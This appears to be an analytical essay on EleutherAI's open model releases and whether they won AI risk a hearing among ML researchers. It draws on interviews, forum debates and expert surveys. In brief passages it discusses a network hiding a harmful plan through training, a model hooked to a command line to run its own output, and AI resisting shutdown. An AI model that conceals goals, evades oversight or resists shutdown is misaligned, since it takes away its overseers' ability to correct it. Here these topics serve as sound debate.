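Supporters of Leahy's view can answer that open models helped with AI risk even when nobody mentioned it. As Black and colleagues had hoped when they released GPT-NeoX-20B, academics did use EleutherAI's models for research that matters to alignment. In a well-known example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where a language model stores a fact and whether the fact can be changed there.

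To find the place, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded all the network's internal states. In the second they added random noise to the numbers standing for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. The third run was as noisy as the second, except that they restored a single internal state to its value from the first. The importance of that state is the amount of probability it brings back:

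$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward steps, and little came from attention.

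Meng and colleagues therefore treated one feed-forward matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$ identifies the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ gives another list $v$, which contains what the model knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they worked out the list $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", then changed the matrix so that the Space Needle's key $k_*$ produced it:

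$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ leaves exactly $v_*$ on the right. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other facts. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

These figures are for the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published itself. The editing tests also used GPT-J, which was a useful check that the method worked on more than one network because it has four times as many parameters. EleutherAI therefore made the study more convincing, but the study could have been done without it.

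GPT-J mattered more to the follow-up, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Tracing had suggested editing GPT-J at layer 6, but the paper reports that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Open weights make this kind of correction easy, since anyone who doubts a claim about a network's internals can test it on the same network.

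### Using a model and hearing its makers

Research like this could matter for AI risk, because a method that finds where a network represents the Space Needle's location might eventually help find where it represents a plan to deceive someone, which is close to the first research project that Black and colleagues proposed. But Meng and colleagues didn't need to believe that networks form such plans to do the study. In their introduction, they present it as a question about how models store knowledge and don't mention catastrophe. They had to pay attention to EleutherAI's engineering, though, and they note that their method also applies to models like GPT-J, which run attention and feed-forward steps in parallel.

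David Bau, who shared first authorship of the study, did have a connection to AI risk through a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. It began supporting his research in April 2022, two months after the paper appeared, and later recommended another $562,128 over two years from the same programme that funded EleutherAI. But the grants don't show what Bau himself thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

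If academics do useful alignment research for their own reasons, people worried about AI risk get much of what they wanted, whether or not the academics share their beliefs. That is a good defence of releasing the models, but anyone who makes it concedes that the models did not win AI risk a hearing. In that case the models helped as research tools, which work equally well for someone who has never heard of the people who made them.

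### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, had certainly heard the argument. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. That September, Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

Belrose argued that to make progress, alignment researchers need to try their methods on real systems and correct them when they fail, and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. The years before GPT-3 had been a pause of this sort, in which theorists had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Belrose thought their work, including MIRI's, achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas.

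Belrose also expected any real pause to cover software and not chips. The computing power one can buy for a given price had been doubling about every 2.5 years, so after a ten-year pause it would have grown by

$$2^{10/2.5} = 16$$

times. Developers could use all of that as soon as the pause ended, and AI would improve abruptly. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this, because they leave people no time to notice mistakes and fix them. One reader objected to the starting point, which was that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof because governments don't pause most new technologies. Most new technologies, the reader replied, have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe.

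Belrose, an interpretability researcher, was also fairly optimistic about alignment itself. Most children turn out reasonably well even though nobody can read or adjust the connections in their brains, whereas people can read and change every weight in a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights to improve the network's score, and Belrose argued that this would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not improve the score.

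This argument seems hasty. A network that behaved well throughout training while keeping such a plan for later might score just as highly, so the argument depends on training tending to produce simpler networks that have no plan. Being able to read every weight also doesn't mean understanding them, since researchers with complete access to GPT-J still drew the wrong conclusion about where to edit a fact.

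Still, this is a full hearing by the standard set out earlier. Belrose took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, said which premises were wrong and explained what followed. EleutherAI evidently accepted someone who rejected the policy its co-founder's new company favoured, which *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* describes as close to "shut it all down". But Belrose worked in a group whose leaders considered alignment very important, and did research that an AI risk funder paid for. Biderman told the Senate that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models. Most of them had no such reason to reply to the argument for AI risk, or even to know about it.

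## The case that the hearing cost too much, and EleutherAI's reply

Belrose thinks that slowing AI down would make a catastrophe more likely. Many people who share the founders' fears think it would make one less likely, and their complaint about EleutherAI is different. They object that the group built language models and gave them away. If powerful AI may kill everyone, they argue, that kind of work brings the danger closer. They can still grant that the work won AI risk some attention.

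### Adding to the danger one warns of

Hobbhahn and Räuker, who described the views of safety-minded people on the forum LessWrong in 2022, use "acceleration" for anything that shortens the time until AI can transform the world. Some of the people they describe oppose all acceleration until researchers understand alignment better. Others accept a little as a side effect, because they think making up-to-date systems safe requires working with them. A more ambitious group wants careful people to build the best models first and then decide who may use them. EleutherAI could use only the side-effect defence, because it could not control who used its models once it had published the weights.

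An EleutherAI member argued in the comments that its models were far behind the best ones and so added very little to progress towards human-level AI, whereas alignment research might need large models if it was ever to work on such a system. The reply was that if access helps researchers who care about safety, it also helps those who don't.

A rough calculation helps to show how strong this reply is. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from keyword searches that about one AI paper in a hundred concerns safety. Suppose the users of a free model divide up the same way, each safety project does an amount of good $b$, and each other project does an amount of harm $h$. Releasing the model is then worthwhile only if

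$$0.01\,b > 0.99\,h$$

so a safety project has to do 99 times as much good as another project does harm. That sounds hopeless, but $h$ is probably tiny in most cases. Somebody who adapts GPT-J to summarise contracts does next to nothing to hasten a dangerous system, and the people best placed to hasten one mostly worked at companies with better models of their own. The reply has more force against the Pile, which some of those companies used, so one can't defend it by pointing out that EleutherAI's own models were weak.

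Anyone who fears AI and wants influence over it faces some version of this problem. In *Anonymous advice*, a collection published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, eleven experts disagreed about whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One wished the laboratories would slow down, and another saw considerations of similar weight on both sides. The charity's guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* lists career capital (skills, contacts and reputation) among the main attractions of such jobs and the risk of substantial harm among the drawbacks. Leahy's "street cred" is a form of career capital, meant to serve a cause. He and his friends were adding a new team to the field instead of joining an existing one, which makes their responsibility greater, but their team was far behind the leaders.

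There is a moral side to this as well. Nobody can recall published weights, so a few volunteers were making a permanent decision on behalf of everyone who might have to live with the results. Decisions of this kind tend to go to whoever is most optimistic. If ten groups could each release a harmful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

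$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A careful group should therefore not go ahead on its own conviction alone. EleutherAI's members had discussed the trade-off at length, but mostly with each other.

### Steering a server full of volunteers

According to the anonymous critics of Conjecture, several people who worked on AI risk warned Leahy privately that an open-source collective would be hard to control. One of them was Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety. The prediction was a good one, but the critics don't say how they know about the warnings, and neither Hendrycks's exact words nor Leahy's answer is on record.

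In 2019 Leahy could stop the release of his GPT-2 copy just by changing his mind, because it was his. EleutherAI's models belonged to a group of people who, Phang and colleagues report, had come together to make a public model. A leader who withheld one would have been asking them to give up their reason for joining. Leahy also had little authority over them, and told Trazzi that getting anything done was like herding cats.

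Leahy had even less influence over people who left. He told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything, but that several groups loosely associated with it did. He strongly disagreed with them. He told Trazzi that some people had split off from EleutherAI and were making things he thought were a bad idea. He once had to explain publicly that CarperAI, an offshoot, was not part of the group. The critics made the same complaint about Stability AI, a company that recruited much of its first team from the server. A founder isn't responsible for everything former members do, but people who learn to train large models in a group without membership or employment contracts can take the skill anywhere, and Hendrycks's warning applied to them too.

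People also used the models in ways their makers would not have chosen. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy recalled a visitor who came to the server well before ChatGPT. The visitor had connected a downloaded open language model to a command line, so that the computer carried out whatever the model wrote, and cheerfully reported that it was trying to install some software. Leahy was amused but also wondered what on earth the visitor was doing. The model was too weak to do much damage. In the same interview, he argued that nobody would be able to switch off a dangerous AI, partly because hobbyists all over the world were already running open-source systems on their own machines, but he didn't mention that he had helped to start this practice.

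Michaël Trazzi's defence of the releases unintentionally gives a better explanation of how this happens. After interviewing Leahy, Trazzi asked on LessWrong who could have known that the server would grow to thousands of people. Trazzi added that once the project was well under way, the founders could hardly delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that the models should stay private after all. Another user, Ofer, quoted this passage and replied that it described a general pattern that could contribute to risks to humanity's survival.

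Such a project never reaches a good moment to stop. At first it seems too unlikely to succeed for anyone to worry about, and by the time it succeeds, too many people have put too much into it. EleutherAI's first year fits this pattern quite well. The founders had not expected to get far, but they promised CoreWeave an open model in January 2021 and released GPT-Neo in March. Leahy did not publish his full argument for releasing such models until June. He may well have believed it all along, but by then concluding the opposite would have been very awkward.

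The volunteers could have kept working and limited who got the weights, so Trazzi was exaggerating when he suggested that the only alternative was to delete the server. EleutherAI did eventually stop building larger models, but only when others had overtaken it and making another would have brought much less prestige.

### Ambition and judgement

Trazzi was replying to a LessWrong user called lc, whose objection was more personal. lc argued that most ambitious people first look for the plan that will raise their status and only then check it against their conscience, which a clever person can usually find an argument to satisfy. lc compared this to trying to stop an AI from turning everything into paperclips by requiring it to win a debate with an ethics professor first. The AI would persuade the professor and then make the paperclips anyway.

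lc then told a story about Leahy. A man with a talent for ML wants status, and the only way he can see to get it is to publish models that many people use, which brings dangerous AI nearer. He looks for a reason why this is acceptable after all and finds one: he will build a famous group and use his fame to spread concern about alignment. lc likened this to "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Later the man asks himself again how to raise his status, and starts a company. lc did not claim to know that this was what had happened, only that everything Leahy had done was compatible with it, and allowed that EleutherAI might have done more good than harm.

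lc soon retracted the comment and left it up with the text crossed out. The reason was fairness. lc felt bad about attacking somebody who was doing good that lc wasn't doing, and added that most people in the industry deserved the lecture far more than Leahy. This retraction did not withdraw the reasoning, and the other users went on discussing it.

Trazzi thought speculating about hidden motives would not help anyone align AI, and that people who had once advanced capabilities needed to be able to change course without facing an inquiry. Another user called the comment "Kremlinology of the heart" and said it punished the wrong people, since nobody questions the motives of those who are openly selfish. A third did not mind people seeking status if it made them work harder on alignment. But one user argued that motives deserve scrutiny when somebody has a lot of influence, answers to few people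 and is doing something that could go badly wrong. Ofer added that conflicts of interest also justify scrutiny, and that an unconscious wish for status can distort the choices of someone who sincerely wants to do good.

The story lc tells is a weak accusation against Leahy. A sincere person who believed that models would win AI risk a hearing would have done the same things, so his actions hardly favour either explanation. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to look at cases where serving the cause conflicted with raising his status. Leahy says, for example, that EleutherAI kept an important discovery to itself when publishing it would have made the group well known. If true, this is some evidence in his favour.

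The argument works better as a warning about the plan. Unlike money earned to give, which can be counted and is gone once donated, standing stays with the person who earned it. That person also has to judge whether it is helping the cause, usually from conversations with people who have just become friendlier to them. Leahy's evidence that EleutherAI changed minds largely concerns people he knew. He may be right about them, but he was badly placed to notice if he was wrong.

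### Why release a large language model?

EleutherAI answered its critics in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a short post Leahy wrote for its blog in June 2021. He called AI safety one of the most important problems, if not the most important, and said that the group was "quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. He saw safety research as the benefit.

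He argued that some of that research needs the weights of a large model. He gave much the same reasons he had given Rutt, and added that researchers with little money should be able to take part. This is the best-supported part of the post. Even the critics of Conjecture agree that EleutherAI's models made valuable safety research possible, and they mention that Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley used GPT-J widely. It is less clear how much of the work needed a model larger than GPT-2.

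Leahy next argued that models of this size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 had existed for a year and no malicious AI had taken over. But GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, so that year shows only that a model is safe when its owner can watch how people use it and cut them off. People can retrain an open model, or connect it to a command line as the visitor to the server did. Still, EleutherAI's models were much weaker than GPT-3, and it was reasonable to think they couldn't cause a catastrophe by themselves. Most of the critics would agree. They were worried about later, stronger systems, and a harmless model can still help somebody build a dangerous one.

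Leahy replied that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper. The paper had shown that the method was simple and that a bigger model would work better, so anyone with enough money could now build one. He listed six large models from other organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Huawei, and noted that OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. He later told Trazzi that critics who blamed EleutherAI for drawing attention to scaling were judging with hindsight. He said everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had already understood scaling, and only the alignment community had missed it.

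He is surely right about those companies, but the 99% is a guess, and it compares the release with the wrong thing. OpenAI could not undo the damage it had done, so EleutherAI had to decide whether the good from a release would exceed the harm still to come. Even a small share of the total harm could be too large to ignore for people who fear AI as much as the founders did. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the GPT-3 paper raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. One per cent of that is one chance in ten thousand, or 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

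This argument also conflicts somewhat with the one about research. If anyone can build a large language model, academics don't need EleutherAI's, and if academics can't build one, some of the people who would misuse it can't either. Leahy tried to avoid the problem by saying that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do over 99% of the damage. Those actors can afford to train their own models, while the researchers who would benefit from a free one can't. This is plausible for governments and large companies, but less so for spammers. He went too far when he wrote that if random volunteers could put together such a model, just about anyone could. The volunteers never built a model the size of GPT-3, even with donated hardware.

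Leahy's last argument answered the many people who wanted to restrict language models because they feared a flood of propaganda. He replied that withholding a model would not fix a society that was so easy to deceive, that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were more serious threats, and that a company can look responsible while giving up almost nothing by selling access instead of publishing weights. He called language models "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had coped with faked photographs without banning the software or forbidding people to study it. This is a fair answer to OpenAI's early warnings, but a delay can be useful without solving the problem, because it gives people time to prepare. His argument also doesn't address whether somebody will lose control of a future AI.

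Black and colleagues also argued in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper that companies which think language models too dangerous to publish still use them, so these companies really believe that other people shouldn't have them. They thought a company or government rich enough to train such a model was far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual. They accepted that a release might speed up capabilities research, but judged that the benefits were greater.

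Neither text deals with the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, that laboratories need to get into the habit of withholding models before anyone builds a dangerous one. He clearly still believed this in 2022, when he told the Open Source Initiative that somebody would eventually create a truly dangerous system and that he hoped they would be able to withhold it. If people who feared AI published their models at once, others would find it harder to form the habit of withholding theirs.

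### What EleutherAI would not publish

The 2021 post did set a limit: EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy has repeated this example several times to show that EleutherAI decided case by case. But a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would take nearly 400 million times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, so EleutherAI was promising to withhold something it had no chance of building. The example does not settle whether to release a model ten times the size of GPT-3, or a smaller one that is more capable because its makers trained it better.

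Leahy gave a more convincing sign of restraint when he told Trazzi that EleutherAI had found at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else in the world, and had kept both secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model much better at problems such as arithmetic by getting it to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group later published that idea. Leahy did not name the other. He thought he had shown Yudkowsky an early draft about chain of thought, so there may be a witness, but it is very hard to check who was first to an idea that requires only a prompt.

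Keeping a prompt secret and releasing weights both follow from the belief that most of the damage happens when people learn that something is possible. Someone who believes this should keep quiet about new abilities and worry much less about copies of what everyone has already seen. Leahy applied this to himself too. He told Clearer Thinking that he had been extremely concerned for years about programs that run a language model in a loop, so that it makes a plan, acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. He hardly spoke about them until AutoGPT made the idea famous in 2023. But the visitor with the command line had already got part of the way there alone with a downloaded model, and keeping an idea quiet achieves less when anyone can experiment on the weights and come across it.

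### Access for some researchers first

In his post, Leahy argues for letting researchers study large models. He doesn't discuss winning their respect, which has different requirements. Safety researchers need access to the weights, but a public release isn't necessary for that. Work is credible only if outsiders can check it, as Leahy had learned from his GPT-2 copy, but a few independent testers could have done that.

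The critics of Conjecture therefore thought that EleutherAI had missed an obvious middle course. They found Leahy's case for release plausible and regarded the question as open, but they called it an "unforced error" that the group made no gesture towards caution, such as giving vetted researchers early access and publishing the weights later. Staged access would have served most of the research that the post describes. It would also have shown ML researchers that people could be serious about open science and still hold something back, which was close to what the founders wanted to tell them.

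Limiting the weights to researchers would have been hard. Somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher, and a Discord server with many pseudonymous members was poorly equipped to do that. OpenAI had the staff, but it still had far more applicants for GPT-3 than places, and the people it turned away were the ones EleutherAI most wanted to help. Weights are also easy to copy, so one careless recipient could have leaked them and ended the restriction. And nobody seriously took up EleutherAI's offer of training snapshots on request, which suggests that having to ask puts people off, although few would have needed the snapshots once they had the finished model.

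But these difficulties concern a long restriction. A short one was clearly possible, because for a week in February 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was available only through the service that CoreWeave and its partner were selling. EleutherAI could have used that week, or extended it to a few months, to let alignment researchers look at the model first.

The middle course would have been less effective as outreach. ML researchers liked EleutherAI largely because it gave its work to everyone, and a group that made them apply would have looked like a poorer version of OpenAI. The volunteers might also have left. The critics most wanted to change this open access, which had made the releases popular. The popularity also had a downside. The critics were confident that nobody should publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model, and they feared that strong messages in favour of open source would make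 this harder to say. Leahy acknowledged to the Open Source Initiative that people mistook EleutherAI for a group that wanted everything public, and said he understood why.

Conjecture, Leahy's next organisation, reversed the default and keeps its research private unless it finds a reason to publish. Its rationale is that considering the consequences beforehand is better than limiting the damage afterwards. Leahy insists that he did not change his mind. He says that a company can keep secrets that volunteers on a server can't, and that EleutherAI had always weighed each release separately.

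He has been less certain about the releases themselves. He told the Open Source Initiative that some of EleutherAI's effects "may not have been a good idea", and told Trazzi that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake. He didn't think it was, but he accepted that people could reasonably disagree. He reasoned that Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J, that the alignment organisation Redwood Research had used the GPT-Neo models, and that building the models had taught him things that helped him set up Conjecture. Elsewhere in the interview he praised the server's influence on ML researchers, but he did not give it as a reason for releasing the model.

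## Did ML researchers change their minds, and was EleutherAI a cause?

As evidence that the server had changed minds, Leahy said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. He also said he knew several professors who had come to the server because of scaling and then decided that alignment might be important. Both claims could be true even if EleutherAI persuaded few people, because some of the earliest members were already worried about AI.

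### The members who changed jobs

Leahy did not name the five, but most were probably the founders, who left for alignment jobs at Conjecture and OpenAI. Ben Wang, who wrote the code for GPT-J, also joined OpenAI, but EleutherAI describes that job as language-model research, so Wang may be the fifth.

The founders already cared about alignment when they started EleutherAI. Leahy was making the case for it in the 2020 discussion listed in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, and Gao's Pile paper cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom. EleutherAI gave them the skills and contacts to get paid to work on it. This changed their careers more than their opinions, but it was useful to a field with so few researchers.

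The figure of four in five also depends on who counts as core. In EleutherAI's account of its second year, Stability AI hired most of the people who had worked on generating images from text. Another member founded CarperAI to build open tools for training models on human feedback, as OpenAI had done, and it soon had 13 full-time staff. Wes Brown found GPT-Neo while looking for software that writes stories, then worked on the systems behind NovelAI and goose.ai. He described this as a career shift into machine learning infrastructure. The server was evidently also good at recruiting people to build AI products. Nobody seems to have counted how many members went each way.

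### One engineer and no named professors

The best testimony is a first-hand account from Shivanshu Purohit, the engineer who joined out of curiosity about the plan to copy GPT-3. In July 2021, Purohit wrote on EleutherAI's blog about focusing on AI safety "for the first time in my life" because of the group's attention to alignment, and about realising how dangerous a superhuman intelligence could be. Purohit later worked on Pythia, a set of models for studying how networks change during training, so the interest in understanding networks seems to have lasted.

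But Purohit was near the start of a career, and credited friends made at EleutherAI with helping to find a first stable job. That differs from the case of an established researcher who ignored essays and then listened to people who had trained a model. Purohit also became curious about the group in August 2020, before it had a model to show. The testimony supports Leahy's claim that people on the server picked up alignment from those around them, but it is much weaker support for the claim that finished models were what got researchers to listen.

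Other members wrote for the same anniversary post, mostly about the people and the work. Jason Phang, a doctoral student at New York University, valued the casual conversation. Laurence Golding had been bored, and Janko Prester got in because ML engineers need JavaScript but hate it. A year and a half later, EleutherAI published eight more reflections, none of which describes a change of mind about AI risk. One was by Alex Turner, who wrote as TurnTrout and had worked on alignment for years. Another was by Belrose, who joined after a friend mentioned the interpretability research and was grateful for computing time and volunteers. These reflections are little evidence either way, because they were short notes of thanks and nobody had asked about AI risk.

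The professors would be the most important cases, but Leahy didn't name them, and no professor seems to have said publicly that EleutherAI changed their mind about alignment. They may well exist. An academic could have met people who worried about AI through the interpretability reading group, for example, which invited authors to present their papers. But the evidence is Leahy's recollection alone, and he said only that they concluded alignment "seems important potentially", which a professor could believe without doing anything about it.

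In 2022, Samuel Bowman, Phang's doctoral supervisor, publicly urged researchers in his field to engage with AI safety. Phang connects him to EleutherAI, but almost any two people who work on language models are as closely connected, so the link doesn't show who influenced whom.

### How a group can change without persuading anyone

EleutherAI describes a growing interest in alignment among its core members, but this may partly reflect who stayed. Suppose 100 people join a server and 30 already worry about AI. If 40 remain a year later, including 28 of the worried ones, the share who worry has risen from 30% to 70% without anybody changing their mind.

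People also choose what to join, so their views may predate joining. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI and human extinction. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ML researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Anyone who surveyed the audience only afterward would have found a great deal of concern and might have credited the speakers with it.

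EleutherAI had a milder version of this problem, since people also came for the models, the art and the biology. The best evidence for Leahy's view would be people who arrived with no interest in alignment and then developed one, and Purohit is the only clear example on record.

### What ML researchers told the surveys

Concern about AI risk among experts is older than EleutherAI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The 170 respondents put the chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Some came from conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general intelligence, so they were unusually interested in the question. The 29 who came from a list of the most cited AI authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 18%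 for all respondents.

The research group AI Impacts has since surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, by far the largest. Respondents read a quotation of Stuart Russell's argument that a machine will pursue exactly the objective people give it, even if that objective leaves out something they care about, and were asked whether this is an important problem. The table compares answers across the three published rounds.

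| Year | Respondents | Want society to give AI safety research more priority | Call Russell's problem very important or among the most important | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 58% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 54% | 5% |

The last column gives the chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be as bad as human extinction, assuming somebody builds it. Not every respondent answered every question.

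Nearly all the increase came before AI Impacts ran its second round in the summer of 2022, and so before ChatGPT. EleutherAI existed for the last two of the six years between the two rounds. Leahy could fairly say that ML researchers became friendlier to alignment while he was trying to persuade them. But there was no survey in between, so the change may have been complete before EleutherAI's server opened.

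In the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 to 48 years, depending on the wording, as IFLScience reported. But the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, the figure cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

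These percentages are rough. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents about the chance of the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, though this can't be more likely than the outcome from AI in general. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are overrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. That could inflate the answers in every round, but it wouldn't explain a rise between rounds that used the same wording.

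### Different questions, very different answers

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. Newer figures come from University College London, which surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The survey also included an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Of these, 3.4% were about existential risk, 4.0% were about alignment and control, and 10.6% were about malicious use.

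The question measures which worry comes to mind first, so the answers don't show that the essays and EleutherAI failed. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

For his paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly about the arguments. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the others may have known the argument without its name. Even so, 21% is low for the field's central argument, five years after EleutherAI began and two years after extinction became front-page news. It suggests that many researchers came to accept AI risk as a respectable worry without following the reasoning. Field also found that the people least familiar with such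 ideas were the least concerned. He takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, although people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years, with losses of $100 billion enough to count as catastrophic. The panel was not a sample of ML researchers.

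The most recent survey points to a larger change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, which is a stronger position than wanting more safety research. But this is a view about policy, and someone can hold it because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction. Belrose's case shows that someone can also take extinction seriously and oppose a pause.

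### Ninety-seven conversations

Surveys rarely reveal whether people have thought about an argument, so in early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them picked at random from authors at two large ML conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to avoid being switched off. Roughly half found each argument valid. The rest often doubted that such systems would ever exist, or expected people to fix the problems as they came up, much as Ng and LeCun had.

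Gates wrote to the interviewees again some months later. About half of those who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about one in seven said it had led them to do something new at work.

These interviews are some evidence against Leahy's view. Gates had not trained a large language model and had no street cred in his sense, but dozens of ML researchers listened to the argument for AI risk and answered it on its merits. A polite request from someone at Stanford was apparently enough to get a hearing. The interviewees had agreed to take part, so they were more open-minded than average, and they may have overstated the lasting effects because they liked the interviewer. But Leahy's professors were self-selected too, since they had chosen to visit the server. Most of the interviews took place within weeks of the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, so one added question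 about EleutherAI would have been very informative.

### Which arguments ML researchers like

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran a study called "What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?". They showed 28 authors from ML conferences eight introductions to AI risk, a mix of essays and recorded talks. The participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

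The researchers liked "More Is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose laboratory used GPT-J, best. A talk by Gates about the interviews came second, followed by Bowman's essay, essays by John Schulman of OpenAI and by Russell, and a talk by Paul Christiano. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, although people already concerned about AI risk thought highly of both. Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers prefer technical material written for them, usually by other ML researchers, to philosophical material.

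This fits Leahy's general idea quite well, since the most popular text came from someone who trains neural networks and the least popular came from someone who doesn't. But the study can't show that the writer's background was the reason, because style varied with it. ML researchers tend to write technically and use examples from ML, while philosophers tend not to. The pieces also differed in length, date, format and argument, and eight pieces and 28 raters are too few to separate these influences.

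Some of the ranking is even evidence against the idea that the messenger's standing mattered. Russell and Christiano have excellent credentials, but both ranked below Gates, who was not an ML researcher. Gates was also helping to run the study, so raters may have been kind. Gates's talk had an unusual advantage because it was about what other ML researchers thought. Steinhardt's essay drew on cases where larger models had suddenly done something new, such as GPT-3 learning from examples in its prompt. Any author would have struggled to make that case in 2015. If style and evidence matter this much, EleutherAI's founders may have gained more from learning how ML researchers talk than from having their names on a model.

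### Other things that happened

GPT-3 is the hardest rival cause to separate from EleutherAI, because EleutherAI was a reaction to it. OpenAI described the model about six weeks before the server opened, so everyone who met EleutherAI's volunteers could already have been surprised by GPT-3. A professor who came to the server because of scaling must already have been impressed by it. But GPT-J let people without access to GPT-3 try a similar model, so some of GPT-3's influence may have reached researchers through EleutherAI, and it isn't obvious which of the two should get the credit for that.

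The safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic grew during the same years. They published in the usual ML venues and, unlike EleutherAI, could pay salaries. They also had some influence on members of EleutherAI's Discord server. CarperAI's founder, for instance, wanted open versions of the human-feedback models that OpenAI had released. A well-paid alignment job at a famous laboratory probably did more to convince young researchers choosing a field that the subject was respectable than the attitudes they encountered on Discord.

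ChatGPT came too late to explain the increase between 2016 and 2022. It does explain much of how people felt about AI afterwards. Bengio has said that it changed his view of how urgent the problem was. In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to warn about AI in public. He and Bengio then joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

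These warnings were close to an ideal test of the idea that credibility wins people over. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, which gave them more credibility than any volunteer with a 20-billion-parameter model. They got a wide hearing, but it didn't change researchers' average estimate of the risk, at least at first. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, run about five months after the statement, the answers on risk had barely moved or had gone down. Perhaps the argument had already reached most of the people who were going to accept it, or perhaps the surveys are too crude to detect a change.

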